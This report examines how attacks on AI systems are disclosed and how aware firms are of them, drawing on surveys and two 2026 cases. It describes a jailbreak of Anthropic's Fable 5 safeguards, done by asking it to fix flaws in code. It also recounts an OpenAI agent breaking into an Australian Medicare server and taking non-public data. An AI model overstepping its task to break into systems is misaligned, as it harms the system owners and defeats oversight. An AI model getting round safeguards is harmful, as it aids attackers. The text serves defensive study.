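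A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Some cards report how often prompt injection succeeded in tests, and a deployer could use this rate when choosing a model. The furniture retailer would still have to work out what the rate means for an assistant that opens attachments and issues refunds.

AI developers also brief governments privately. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings covered how the companies' new models could affect the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models through distillation. OpenAI said it had also briefed other committees and the White House around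 that time. Axios described the sessions as among the first the companies had given lawmakers on the cyber threats from their new models. Because the briefings were classified, water companies and hospitals could not learn from them directly.

Six weeks later, the Frontier Model Forum's director told a House subcommittee that policymakers' awareness of how fast AI's hacking abilities were improving had been "relatively low". Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, argued that recent models followed long-running trends and should not have been a surprise. He said that many developers already had voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. If so, those channels had not kept policymakers well informed. Meserole wanted to strengthen them rather than build new ones, a position that also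 suits the companies that fund the Forum.

Access also varies between governments. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* links to a later report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

### Why developers share or stay silent

A developer has practical reasons to report an attack. A government agency may be able to identify the attacker, and a warning to other developers can stop the attacker from switching to another provider. A detailed threat report also advertises the company's vigilance. Publicity about distillation can support a developer's requests for government action against foreign competitors.

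However, a public description of a weakness can help attackers while the weakness remains, and it can frighten customers and investors. By June 2026 Anthropic, which investors then valued at $965 billion, had filed to sell its shares to the public. Customers may also object if they learn that staff read their conversations, even to catch a thief.

Companies also face legal uncertainty when sharing security information. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what they can share without breaking antitrust or export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. A company lawyer who is unsure of the answers will probably advise sharing less, or waiting.

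Ordinary customers have no similar list of channels. A developer that finds an injection campaign can adjust its filters and tell nobody, so the retailer's staff won't know to stop the assistant from opening attachments.

### The Mythos and Fable dispute

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards against hacking. The dispute over Anthropic's models that month began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, found a way around those safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the weakness with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

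The next afternoon, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Accounts of those two days conflict. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no sign of a national security concern before it set a 90-minute deadline. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), officials said they had spent a day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, including in several tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another source in that article said Amazon had been answering a government request for feedback, which doesn't fit the story of a chance remark. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed how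 Anthropic had responded to the concerns.

The two sides also did not share an account of the weakness. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

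Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

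Developers and governments had no agreed scale for deciding how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

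The scale helps explain how the two sides could disagree about the same technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the last two because asking a model to fix code takes little skill. An official who had heard only that a simple request defeated the safeguards had reason to worry, even if an engineer who had compared the models could reasonably think the worry was misplaced.

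The department that issued the order includes CAISI, whose researchers could have helped to settle this. Anthropic says that they tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether anyone asked for CAISI's opinion before the department issued the order.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro.

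Anthropic also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication. Anthropic would decide what counted as significant. These promises should give the government earlier information, but they don't entitle customers to the same warnings. The episode may also discourage other companies from reporting flaws to anyone but the developer, because Amazon's finding led to the withdrawal of a product in which Amazon had a large financial interest.

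### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an AI system was the attacker rather than the target. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme. No outside attacker had deceived or hijacked the agent. The case shows how long a developer's knowledge can take to reach a government.

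OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

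Three separate delays followed, dated here in Australian time:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first delay shows that a developer can hold a record without knowing what is in it. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. It began the review after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

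OpenAI chose the second delay. Bot Mutiny reports that the company said it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm, but Services Australia couldn't close the hole in its server during those four weeks because it didn't know about it. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it. OpenAI could have described the hole in a few sentences and sent the rest later.

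When OpenAI did report the breach, it wrote to an inbox that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public. The cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details a week later, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny collected.

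The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The Australian government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

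## How much firms know about attacks on their AI

Surveys conflict on how well firms understand attacks on their AI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) that 24% of one group of businesses had security practices for AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisations checked the security of AI tools before using them. Much of the gap arises because the researchers asked different groups and used different criteria for a yes.

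The older studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers questioned people who build machine learning systems (AI that learns from examples) and did not ask about prompt injection. Their results are best treated as a baseline. Respondents to the later surveys are mostly managers, and many work for organisations that buy their AI from someone else.

### People who build AI, 2020 and 2021

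Microsoft researchers Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. They interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer who built the models and the person in charge of security, who were sometimes the same person.

All 28 organisations said the security of AI mattered to their business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When the researchers asked whether the organisations secured their machine learning systems, three said yes, 22 said no and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28, perhaps by adding those three to the 22, but the share is nearly 90% whether or not they are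 counted.

Kumar and his colleagues also asked each organisation which of 11 attacks would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose model stealing. The researchers suspected that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. None chose an attack through the supply chain or software dependencies, although attackers have since used malicious dependencies against real AI projects.

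The sample was small and contained no start-ups. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where staff have more reason than most to think about attackers, so the average firm at the time probably knew less than those in the sample.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individuals rather than organisations for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They posted a link to an online questionnaire on LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and the researchers excluded 11 students, leaving a sample of 83.

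The questionnaire briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and asked whether respondents had heard of them. Of the respondents, 24% had never heard of any. More than half knew of each attack, but only 10% to 20% had practical experience of it.

Boenisch and her colleagues also gave each person an awareness score, based on familiarity with 13 attacks and defences. They rescaled the raw scores so that the least aware respondent got 0 and the most aware got 1:

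score = (raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

The median score was 0.39, which the researchers describe as relatively low. The scale compares respondents with the best-informed one, so it can show only that most knew much less than that person. It doesn't measure how much any of them knew. The 24% figure is better evidence of ignorance because it doesn't depend on how other people answered.

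The scores are more useful for comparing respondents. About two-thirds of them called securing their models important or very important, but these people scored hardly any better than the rest. The correlation between importance and awareness was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Awareness was more closely related to years of work in machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36, and people who built their own models or tools scored higher than those who only applied ready-made ones. Most respondents had learned about security on the job or on their own, and only 30% had learned about it at university.

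The respondents were unpaid volunteers who knew what the questionnaire was about, so people interested in security were probably more likely to finish it. This would make awareness look higher than it was.

### Experience, knowledge and concern

Grosse and colleagues tried to find out what makes practitioners take attacks seriously. Their 139 respondents worked in at least 26 countries, mainly in Europe and the United States. The main results were:

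- 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, compared with 82% who said they knew about machine learning itself.
- 17.2% thought an attack on their AI within the next year was likely or very likely, while about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.
- 17.3% said that someone had circumvented an AI system at their work.
- 3.6% described an actual attack on machine learning.

The last two figures differ because the researchers asked respondents to describe what had happened. Of the 24 people who reported a circumvention, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using a firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave too little detail to classify. That left five, or 3.6% of the sample.

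Even some of those five are doubtful. Two reported that self-driving vehicles had misread images, but did not think anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third said that people had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances of a job. The other two reported poisoning. In the more detailed case, workers who labelled training data at a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

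The 3.6% figure is an unreliable estimate of how often attackers target firms' AI. Even in a random sample, five cases out of 139 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%, and this sample was not random. Some of the nine vague answers may have referred to real attacks, and respondents could report only attacks they had noticed. The sample also included up to 35 academics with no industry experience, who had less chance to see an attack on a working product.

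Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked respondents about their most pressing security challenges. This tests awareness more strictly than a list of attacks would, because respondents had to think of the dangers themselves. The researchers sorted the answers by subject, and one answer could count under several. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times and worries about data 52 times. Respondents mentioned poisoning only seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once.

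Later the researchers described several attacks and asked how relevant each one was. People who had experienced a circumvention were no more concerned about any of the attacks than people who had not. This may be because most of the reported circumventions had little to do with machine learning, so people learned nothing from them about poisoning or evasion. The researchers could also have missed a modest difference, because only 24 people had experienced a circumvention.

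Respondents who said they already knew about attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant than other respondents did. As a check, the researchers had also included a fake attack, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the finished model. The knowledgeable respondents did not rate this one as more relevant than others did, which suggests that they were not simply more anxious about everything.

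Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear. Learning about poisoning may make people worry about it, or people who already worry may read more about it. If learning causes the worry, informing staff could help before a firm suffers an attack, but otherwise training might attract mainly those who were already concerned.

Respondents who had encountered a circumvention reported more kinds of protection at their organisations. The researchers counted up to seven kinds, including documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Respondents also reported more kinds if they knew about attacks, expected one, or worked at an organisation that had used AI for longer. An incident may lead managers to write a response plan even if it doesn't change what an individual engineer thinks of data poisoning.

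People can know about an attack and still not worry about it. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, which 14 people gave, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. Another respondent's organisation trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself, so an outsider would have had few chances to interfere. Others doubted that any attacker would bother. These may be sound judgements about whether an attack applies to one's own systems, which is the second level of awareness.

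Some reasons were mistaken, however. Five people dismissed evasion by citing their training data, which evasion attacks don't alter. Their answers would look the same as those of the respondent with the clinical studies on a form that recorded only high or low concern.

The share who claimed knowledge of attacks, 28.7%, may be too high for practitioners in general. The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge, and they recruited partly through online groups, including one for users of a toolkit for testing attacks on AI. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or did not find it relevant.

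### British businesses in 2024

The British government's first survey of AI security, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), covered a wider range of firms. The research company IFF interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024, asking for the person responsible for cyber security. All the businesses used AI or planned to, and 50 came from each of seven industry groups.

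Only 239 of the 350 businesses were already using AI. Of those, 40% said they had security practices specifically for it, 47% (about 112 businesses) said they had none, and 13% didn't know.

Some of the practices may not have protected the AI. IFF asked firms that had or planned such practices to describe them, and 29% could not. The most common answer, from 27%, was "firewalls for AI". An ordinary firewall controls traffic between networks and would let through an email containing a hidden instruction. Another 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties, which helps privacy but doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving a model. Only 2% mentioned training staff in cyber security.

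Businesses expected little from their suppliers either. When IFF asked all 350 which security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% named none in particular and 33% were unsure. Only 2% mentioned protection against hacking or cyber attacks, though the others might still reject an unsafe product.

Among firms that had bought ready-made AI products, 31% had AI-specific practices, compared with 63% of those that had paid another company to develop AI for them, though the second figure is based on only 35 firms. Commissioning a system involves writing down what it must do, which gives someone a chance to ask about security, whereas a firm that subscribes to a chatbot may never discuss security.

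Of the roughly 35 surveyed firms that had outsourced development, 11% had found a weakness in the AI service without suffering a breach, and 4% (one or two firms) had suffered a breach.

Some firms did not recognise the AI they used. Some respondents told IFF that they used none of the listed AI technologies but did use something else. Researchers reviewed these answers and found that all of the alternatives belonged on the list. A further 9% of AI users couldn't name the product they used. Someone who doesn't know that a product contains AI is unlikely to realise that a warning about attacks on AI applies to it.

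The results do not represent British business as a whole. IFF deliberately included extra medium-sized and large firms and did not adjust the figures for this. Only 3% of the 10,924 businesses it called completed an interview, although many of the others were ineligible because they had no interest in AI.

### British businesses in 2025

DSIT asked about AI security again in its annual survey of cyber breaches, which the research company Ipsos carried out between August and December 2025. The sample of 2,112 businesses was much larger and designed to represent the whole country.

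Ipsos found that 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process of adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among these businesses (31% of the total), 24% had practices for managing AI security risks, which is about 7% of all British businesses. Not all of the other 93% were exposed to these risks, since 45% of all businesses said AI was not relevant to them.

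The 24% also understates the share of AI users with protection, because it includes firms that are only considering AI and have nothing to protect yet. If every business with protection had already adopted AI, about 35% of adopters would have it (7.4 out of 21). The true figure is probably between 24% and 35%. This is below the 40% from 2024, but the earlier sample contained more large firms, so the two surveys don't show that protection has become less common.

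Another 38% of the group planned to introduce AI security practices within a year, while 31% had no plans to. DSIT did not test whether the practices firms reported would stop an attack.

Firms' reports of breaches provide little information about attacks on AI, because Ipsos had categories for phishing, ransomware and hacked bank accounts, among others, but none for attacks on AI. If a prompt injection caused a business's AI assistant to leak customer records, the business would have to report the incident under another category.

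Few businesses named the government as a source of security advice. When Ipsos asked where they had looked for information in the past year, 27% mentioned outside consultants or IT providers and 1% mentioned the NCSC. Some consultants may pass on the NCSC's advice without their clients knowing where it came from. Even so, what a small firm knows about attacks on AI may depend heavily on what its IT provider knows.

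### International and European surveys

The World Economic Forum surveyed more senior people between August and October 2025. Its 804 respondents, from 92 countries, included 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives, but also academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector. An organisation with a chief information security officer takes security more seriously than a typical small business.

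The share of respondents who said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" rose from 37% in the previous year's survey to 64%. This is probably real progress, although part of the rise could come from a different mix of respondents.

Companies could truthfully answer yes after doing very different amounts of work. One might hire experts to attack a new assistant for two weeks, while another might ask the supplier to tick a box. The furniture retailer could answer yes if its head of IT had read the supplier's security brochure.

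The World Economic Forum found that 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% checked them only once. A single check can soon be out of date. For example, if a supplier later let a retailer's AI assistant change delivery addresses, the original check would not cover that ability. Periodic reviews were more common in organisations that rated themselves highly resilient to cyber attacks (71%) than in those that rated their resilience insufficient (20%).

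Respondents were also worried about AI, but often about something other than attacks on it. The Forum reports that 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The chart behind this figure shows whether people thought each risk had increased or decreased, so the 87% may be only the share who thought AI vulnerabilities had increased. When the Forum asked about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), 34% chose data leaks as their main concern and 29% chose attackers' growing capabilities. An employee can leak data into a chatbot without any attack, and attackers with better tools are a danger even to firms that don't use AI.

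The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveys organisations in sectors that the EU considers critical, such as energy, transport and health. Its *NIS Investments 2025* (2025) is based on a survey of 1,080 professionals, 83% of them at large enterprises. The results are therefore more informative about power companies than about the small firms that make up nearly all of Europe's businesses.

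DataGuidance, a legal research service, summarised figures that appear to come from the section on securing AI in ENISA's *NIS Investments* (2024). Many organisations recognised the risks of AI, but only two-thirds had a written strategy for dealing with them, and 80% had not audited their suppliers for AI-related weaknesses. The lack of supplier audits is the more worrying finding, because most firms get their AI from suppliers. These figures are second-hand and predate the wide use of AI agents.

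Companies that sell security products report far more incidents. Cisco, which makes network and security equipment, publishes an index of how prepared companies are. In 2025, 87% of European organisations in the index said they had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past year (Agence Europe, *According to Cisco, European organisations suffer from “alarming gaps” in their preparedness*). Cisco (2025) says the nearly 2,000 security and business leaders it surveyed in Europe did not know who was behind the survey, which should have made them less likely to give the answers Cisco wanted.

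The 87% is more than twenty times the 3.6% in the study by Grosse and colleagues. The spread of AI between the two studies may explain some of the difference. But "AI-related" is a broad term, and respondents could reasonably have applied it to a phishing email written by a chatbot. Grosse and her colleagues, by contrast, read each description and discarded those that did not concern an attack on machine learning. Cisco also benefits commercially if companies feel unprepared.

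### Which level of awareness each figure measures

Most of these figures bear on only one of the three levels of awareness.

| Level | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The attack exists | 76% had heard of at least one of four attacks | 83 practitioners (Boenisch and colleagues) |
| The attack exists | 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning | 139 practitioners (Grosse and colleagues) |
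| It applies to us | 17.2% thought an attack within a year likely | The same 139 practitioners |
| What to do | 3 of 25 secured their machine learning systems | Organisations, most of them large (Kumar and colleagues) |
| What to do | 40% had AI-specific security practices | 239 British firms using AI, 2024 (DSIT) |
| What to do | 24% had practices for AI security risks | British firms using, adopting or considering AI, 2025 (DSIT) |
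| What to do | 64% assessed AI tools before deployment | 804 mostly senior people, 2025 (World Economic Forum) |

The first two results are compatible, because it is much easier to have heard of one attack than to claim knowledge of the subject. The 17.2% is an imperfect measure of the second level, because a practitioner whose model runs on a closed network could be right to think an attack unlikely and would still be counted as unconcerned.

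The figures from 2024 and 2025 all concern the third level, and they measure what firms have done rather than what their staff understand. An engineer at a small software company with no written process might know which functions to switch off, but the company would still count as unprepared in the surveys.

A test would give better evidence than a questionnaire. Researchers could show staff a receipt with a hidden instruction, ask what their firm's AI assistant would do with it, and then ask whom they would call if it followed the instruction. This would cover all three levels, although it would take longer than a telephone interview and firms might be reluctant to take part.

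### Size and sector

Government surveys found that in 2024, 31% of businesses with fewer than ten staff had AI-specific security practices, compared with 40% of all AI users in the sample. They were more likely to say they expected no particular security features from AI companies (47%, against 39% overall).

The gap between large and small firms is wider for the general security measures they would need if their AI were attacked. In 2025, 76% of large British businesses had a formal plan for responding to cyber incidents, compared with 21% of those with fewer than ten staff. Some 48% of large businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of the smallest. For a firm that buys its AI, such a review may be the only time anyone checks what the product can open, send or delete.

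Larger organisations also seek out more information. In a World Economic Forum survey, 70% of organisations with more than 100,000 employees said they had increased their focus on threat intelligence in response to international tensions, compared with 30% of those with 1,000 or fewer. The largest were also more likely to have increased contact with government agencies or information-sharing groups (49% against 26%).

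However, small businesses are less likely to use AI. DSIT found that 45% of large British businesses and 39% of medium-sized ones had adopted AI tools, compared with 21% of businesses overall. A firm that uses no AI does not need a plan for prompt injection. Small firms that have adopted AI are of most concern, but a general business survey includes too few of them to study in detail.

The academic studies found no effect of company size. Boenisch and colleagues found no significant relationship between company size and employees' awareness, but only five of their respondents worked in companies with ten people or fewer. Grosse and colleagues had more small organisations in their sample and still found that size did not predict attacks or the number of protections.

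These results can be reconciled with the government's. The small organisations in academic samples employ a machine learning practitioner (a start-up with six engineers, for example), while those in the government's surveys may be shops or estate agencies that subscribe to a chatbot. Having someone on the staff who understands how a model works may therefore affect awareness more than the number of employees does. The higher figure for firms that commissioned their AI also suggests this, since those firms had a developer to talk to.

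There is less evidence about differences between industries. Grosse and colleagues found that people at IT security companies were more concerned than others about backdoors, evasion and attempts to discover whose records were in the training data. Healthcare workers were no more concerned than others about that last attack, even though it could expose patients. The sample included only 18 healthcare workers, so the researchers warned that they might have missed a real difference.

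Figures on general cyber security suggest which industries are more likely to hear of new threats. In 2025, 61% of British finance and insurance businesses had looked for outside information on cyber threats in the past year, compared with 37% in retail and wholesale and 26% in transport and storage, though the finance figure is based on only 50 businesses. So a haulage company that uses AI to plan routes or answer customers is less likely than an insurer to see a warning about attacks on that AI, unless its software supplier or IT provider passes one on.

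## Why exposed firms can be the last to know

When an AI system is attacked, the firm using it usually suffers the damage, but the supplier, a researcher or another customer may learn of the attack first. Researchers have documented some of the reasons in interviews with the people who build models. The evidence for other reasons, especially those concerning small firms, is indirect.

### Attacks that look like errors

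When a model gives a wrong answer, staff tend to assume it has made an ordinary mistake, and they are usually right. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The true share of attacks could be higher, because an attack that nobody recognised would either be missing from the data or be counted as a mistake. Still, engineers who have repeatedly traced faults to bad data will expect the next fault to have the same cause.

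Finding the cause of a fault can take weeks, according to Brennen, and a busy firm may not try. If the furniture retailer's assistant refunded a stranger, staff might reverse the payment, reword the assistant's instructions and never open the fake receipt.

Few firms have looked for attacks systematically. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built machine learning models or prepared data for them, and none monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy, one compared recent data with the previous month's, and others waited for clients to complain. Such checks could catch poisoning that spoils many answers. They would probably miss an evasion attack that gets three fraudulent payments past a filter handling a million, because the filter's accuracy would barely change.

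The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone looks. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what firms should record about attacks on AI agents. They note that the EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs. An attacker who plants false notes in an agent's memory a few at a time could take longer than that. The text that misled an agent may exist only during the task.

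Some practitioners treat the absence of known attacks as a reason not to worry. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff. One worked on a product that let the public upload images, and knew that people could misuse this. "But we have not observed that much yet," the participant said, and concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern".

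### What ten quiet years are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak that reasoning can be. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each has a 5% chance of suffering an attack on its AI in any year and a 10% chance of noticing an attack that happens. The chance that a given firm notices an attack in a given year is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

At that rate, a firm notices an attack about once in 200 years. Its chance of noticing nothing for ten years is (1 − 0.005)¹⁰, or about 95%, but its chance of being attacked at least once in that time is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. About 37% of the firms that have noticed nothing in ten years have suffered an attack.

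Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that her firm faces this 5% yearly risk or no risk at all. Ten years without a noticed attack are certain if there is no risk, and still 95% likely if there is. After ten such years, she should therefore lower her estimate that the firm is at risk only slightly, from 50% to 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 1), or about 49%. Even if the firm could notice 90% of attacks, her estimate would fall only to about 39%.

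The result is very different if all 1,000 firms report what they notice to one place.

| | One firm | 1,000 firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 0.05 | 50 |
| Attacks noticed per year | 0.005 | 5 |
| Average time between noticed attacks | 200 years | About 10 weeks |
| Chance of noticing nothing in a year | 99.5% | 0.7% |

If the group noticed no attacks for a year, that would be strong evidence that these firms did not face a 5% risk. A report from one member can also help the others find attacks they missed. If one firm described the sentence that hijacked its assistant, the rest could search their own records for it. If this raised the chance of noticing an attack from 10% to 50%, the group would find 25 attacks a year instead of five.

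Pooling works less well if firms don't report attacks. If only one in five of the firms that noticed an attack reported it, the group would hear of about one attack a year, and there would be about a 37% chance of hearing of none in a given year.

It also matters whether attackers reuse their methods. If someone tried the same trick on 50 of the firms in one week, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one noticed. But a report about an attack designed for a single firm may be of little use to anyone else.

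Nobody knows the real chance of noticing an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked AI practitioners to estimate their own chance on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

### Builders and security staff

Recognising an attack on a model may require the knowledge of both security staff, who know how intruders behave, and model builders, who know what the model's output should look like. In many of the companies that Mink and colleagues studied, the two groups rarely met. One participant, who predicted prices and recommended products for a bank, said of the security team, "We have never worked on a project together".

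The people who handled data were also cut off from those who trained models. This matters for poisoning because an attacker tampers with one team's data and the harm appears later in another team's product. Some data scientists didn't know how their company had collected or checked the data, but still assumed it was safe.

Usually nobody in particular was in charge of protecting the models, either. Some participants said the job belonged to security staff, others to web developers or the company's owner, and only one described a team with that responsibility. Nearly half of the participants had not known about attacks on machine learning, and their employers' security courses dealt with passwords and phishing. Only one participant had put a defence in place.

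Some participants knew about the attacks but misjudged whether their own systems were vulnerable. One, whose company let customers send inputs to its models, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to deceive a model. But sending a carefully altered input could be enough. Another trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the model. But a paying client can try to extract private training data through ordinary queries, which the security team has no reason to block.

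Bieringer and colleagues found the same confusion in their interviews about mental models. When asked about evasion, one participant said an attacker would need to know "which keys we use", which concerns access to computers rather than deceiving a model. Four of the 15 said that attacks on AI were someone else's responsibility, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to carry them out. The participants were much more willing to take ordinary security threats seriously.

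One of the 15 participants had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, and thought the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, the academic name for such attacks. Attackers don't need to know the theory, so a firm can't assume it is safe just because its attackers are unsophisticated.

These interviews are good evidence of how the problem arises, but not of how common it is. Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a website for freelancers, who may have less contact with a company's security team than permanent staff do. Most participants in both studies worked on forecasting, classification and similar tasks rather than on assistants that act for their users. Companies may also have had the two groups work more closely together since then.

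Security staff may have had little experience using AI themselves. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations teams in 17 organisations, cites earlier research in which such teams rarely adopted machine learning tools. The teams blamed unreliable alarms and models they couldn't test properly. Language models are much easier to obtain, so this may be changing quickly.

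### Products with AI inside

The retailer bought its assistant from a software company. That company may rent the language model from a developer and use free code from the internet to connect it to the retailer's email. The retailer sees only the software company's name on the invoice, so if someone publishes a warning about the free code, nobody at the retailer will have heard of the package it names. The British surveys showed that some firms don't even recognise that a product they use contains AI.

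Known flaws can also go unfixed. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The advisories all mentioned language-model components and dated from January 2025 to January 2026. About a fifth of the flaws had no fix when the researchers collected the data, though some may have one now. Even when a fix exists, a customer often can't tell whether its supplier has installed it.

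Suppliers normally learn of a flaw before their customers do. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures this delay for software in general using the "disclosure gap", the number of days between a supplier reserving an identification number for a flaw and the publication of the entry. The true delay is at least as long, because the supplier may have known about the flaw before reserving the number. In the meantime, customers don't know to take precautions.

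A supplier may also never hear of a flaw that someone else has found. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) covers the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI. Only 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, and 18% explicitly mentioned flaws in AI. Model providers were the most likely to mention them. Many sellers of AI applications had generic policies that did not address AI security, and a retailer is more likely to deal with one of these sellers than with the model's developer.

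### Small firms

In a small firm, the person who has to read warnings and act on them may also look after the laptops and the tills.

Specialists are expensive. One person Mink and colleagues interviewed, who worked in defence, thought that properly protecting models against attacks would take three or four experts and millions of dollars a year. The retailer doesn't need such a team to protect a bought assistant, but it needs someone who can understand a notice from the supplier and switch off the refund function.

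*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that AI agents have become too complex for typical developers or users to secure. It says that developers often leave security to customers who can't fully judge the risks, and calls for ready-made protections that require no expertise. If suppliers provided these, it would matter less that a small firm had never heard of prompt injection.

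The evidence that small firms miss warnings about AI is mostly indirect. They are less likely than large firms to have incident plans or review their suppliers, but nobody appears to have measured how many receive these warnings and act on them. A small firm with a good IT provider could be better protected than a large one whose departments don't talk to each other.

### Little reason to report

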